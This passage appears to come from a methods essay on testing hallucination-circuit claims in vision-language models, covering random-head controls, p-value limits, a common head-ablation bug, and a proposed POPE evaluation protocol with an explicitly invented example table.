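They compared each list with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. In the steering test, they forced a set of heads to attend to the part of the image with the correct answer, then to a part with a wrong one, and measured the difference in the correct answer's probability. The 12 lists scored between −0.30 and +0.17, and none reliably beat its random sets. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing a list with only one of them could have made the list look better or worse than random selection.

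Preventing heads from attending to the image gave a much clearer result. The two most necessary lists came from requests such as "Find the truck" and attention measured at the words of the question. They scored about 0.12, which is 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. The 100 heads that attend most to images in general scored −0.002, and sets chosen to cause general damage scored at most 0.025, so neither heavy attention to images nor general damage explains why the two lists are necessary. The steering result is less conclusive because the intervention was very strong, and a pilot at lower strength suggested that several lists might differ from random ones.

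The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) ÷ (R + 1)

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Correcting for testing 12 lists multiplies this by 12, giving 0.57, which is well above the usual limit of 0.05. With 250 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/251, which is 0.048 after the same correction, just below the limit. Liu and colleagues used five random draws, so their smallest possible p-value by this test would be 1/6, even if the hallucination pathway did better than every draw.

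Sandhu and colleagues compared 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B with a single random set of heads matched by layer. They had chosen the 32 heads by their attention and by how ablating them affected hallucinated words. After they trained only these heads, 10% of the captions for 200 images contained a hallucinated object, compared with 40% after the same training on the random heads. The gap is large, but its size is uncertain because the selected heads' figure on the main set of 400 images was 26.5%, and that difference is too large to be chance. The trained model's captions were also shorter than the original ones (28 words instead of 61), so a complete control would compare caption lengths as well.

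### Ablating the wrong thing

Choosing components by ablation also depends on the code removing the right part of the network. An attention sublayer computes a separate output for each head, then multiplies the outputs by a matrix that mixes them. Huang found existing code that tried to ablate a head by zeroing part of the result after this mixing.

To see why that fails, suppose two heads output 2 and 1, and the mixing step produces their sum and difference, (3, 1). Removing the first head would give (1, −1). Setting the first number to zero after mixing gives (0, 1), which is not the result of removing either head.

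In GPT-2 small, the effects measured with the faulty method barely correlated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two sets of measurements had none of their five most important heads in common. This mistake can't affect Liu and colleagues' results, because they scale whole sublayers, but it could affect any study of single heads.

Huang also shows how accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and 0% of a set of arithmetic problems. Ablation can't lower a score of 0%, and when accuracy is near 100%, ablation can make the correct answer much less probable without changing the model's output. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer. POPE's hallucination rate has the same problem on the random split, where it is already so low that it can hardly fall.

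### Specific to the error, or useful for everything?

With the correct method, ablating one of Huang's five selected heads made the right word about a third less probable on average. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect, whether or not they were matched by layer. But the selected heads also affected arithmetic. The evidence that they affected copying more was weak in the original experiment (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274), although it was clear in a smaller model, DistilGPT2. Comparing a set with random heads can therefore show that it matters, but not that it is specific to one task.

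The name "H-neurons" is open to the same doubt. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency. A VLM component found with POPE might likewise make the model agree with whatever the question suggests.

Selecting heads by a single property can also pick out heads that the model hardly uses for the task. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave four VLMs prompts containing several images and looked for heads that identify the image a question refers to. "Pointer heads" attend mostly to that image. "Writer heads" have outputs from which a small trained network can identify it. The best pointer head in each model picked the right one of ten images 79% to 84% of the time.

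But only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointer heads were also among the top 100 writer heads. Park and colleagues found that ablating heads on both lists reduced accuracy more consistently than ablating any other group. Ablating writer-only heads had little consistent effect beyond that of ablating random heads, and ablating pointer-only heads had a modest one. So a head can attend to the right image, or have an output that identifies it, without contributing much to the answer. Heads on both lists may also score higher on each, so the experiment doesn't prove that the combination is what matters.

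### A protocol for a POPE circuit claim

A convincing test of a hallucination circuit could use the 500 POPE photographs as follows.

1. Split the photographs, not the questions. For example, use 250 to choose components, 100 to choose the strength of the intervention and 150 for a single final test. Keep every question about a photograph, and every edited copy of it, in the same group. With three adversarial absent-object questions per photograph and a hallucination rate of 13%, the groups would contain about 98, 39 and 59 wrong "yes" answers. Use the corrected RePOPE labels, which will reduce these numbers somewhat.

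2. Choose components by their average effect on a fixed set of questions, so that the selection doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones. Halve each component's output and record how the logit difference changes, separately for absent and present objects, then add the two averages. A constant push towards "no" cancels out in this sum, whereas removing false evidence of absent objects makes it positive. To concentrate on questions where errors are likely, include only those with a narrow margin in the unmodified model, whether the answer was right or wrong.

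3. Check the chosen components on matched pairs. The best are edited photographs without a chair in which removing the table corrects a wrong "yes". Where no edited copy exists, match each wrong "yes" with a correct "no" that has the same object name, a similar scene and a similar margin.

4. Repeat the selection on resampled photographs and report how often each component returns. Cavus and colleagues treat an average overlap below 0.7 as a warning sign, though they describe this threshold as a rough guideline. List the unselected components whose activity closely follows that of the selected ones.

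5. Compare the set with at least 200 random sets matched by number, type and layer. For heads this is straightforward. For sublayers an exact match is impossible, because each layer has only one attention sublayer and one MLP sublayer, so the controls have to come from neighbouring layers. If each of six sublayers has two suitable neighbours, there are at most 64 such sets, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/65. Test the close correlates from step 4 as a separate control.

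6. On the final photographs, report wrong "yes" answers and missed objects for every condition, including a constant push towards "no" that removes the same number of hallucinations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which concerns neurons linked to invented references, describes two more useful checks. One is to amplify the components, which should increase the errors, and the other is to confirm that the model still produces output in the required format.

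Here is an invented outcome for 450 absent-object and 450 present-object questions:

| | Wrong "yes" | Missed objects | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58 | 60 | 2.24 |
| Selected components halved | 32 | 66 | 2.52 |
| Constant push towards "no" | 32 | 99 | 2.24 |
| Typical matched random set | 60 | 63 | 2.19 |
| Close correlates halved | 36 | 68 | 2.44 |

Halving the selected components removes as many hallucinations as the constant push, with 33 fewer missed objects, so it does more than shift the threshold for saying "yes". If it also did better than halving any of the 200 random sets on both wrong "yes" answers and d′, general damage would be an unlikely explanation. But halving close correlates of the selected components works nearly as well. The result would therefore support the claim that a group of related components contributes to hallucination, without justifying singling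 out the selected ones.
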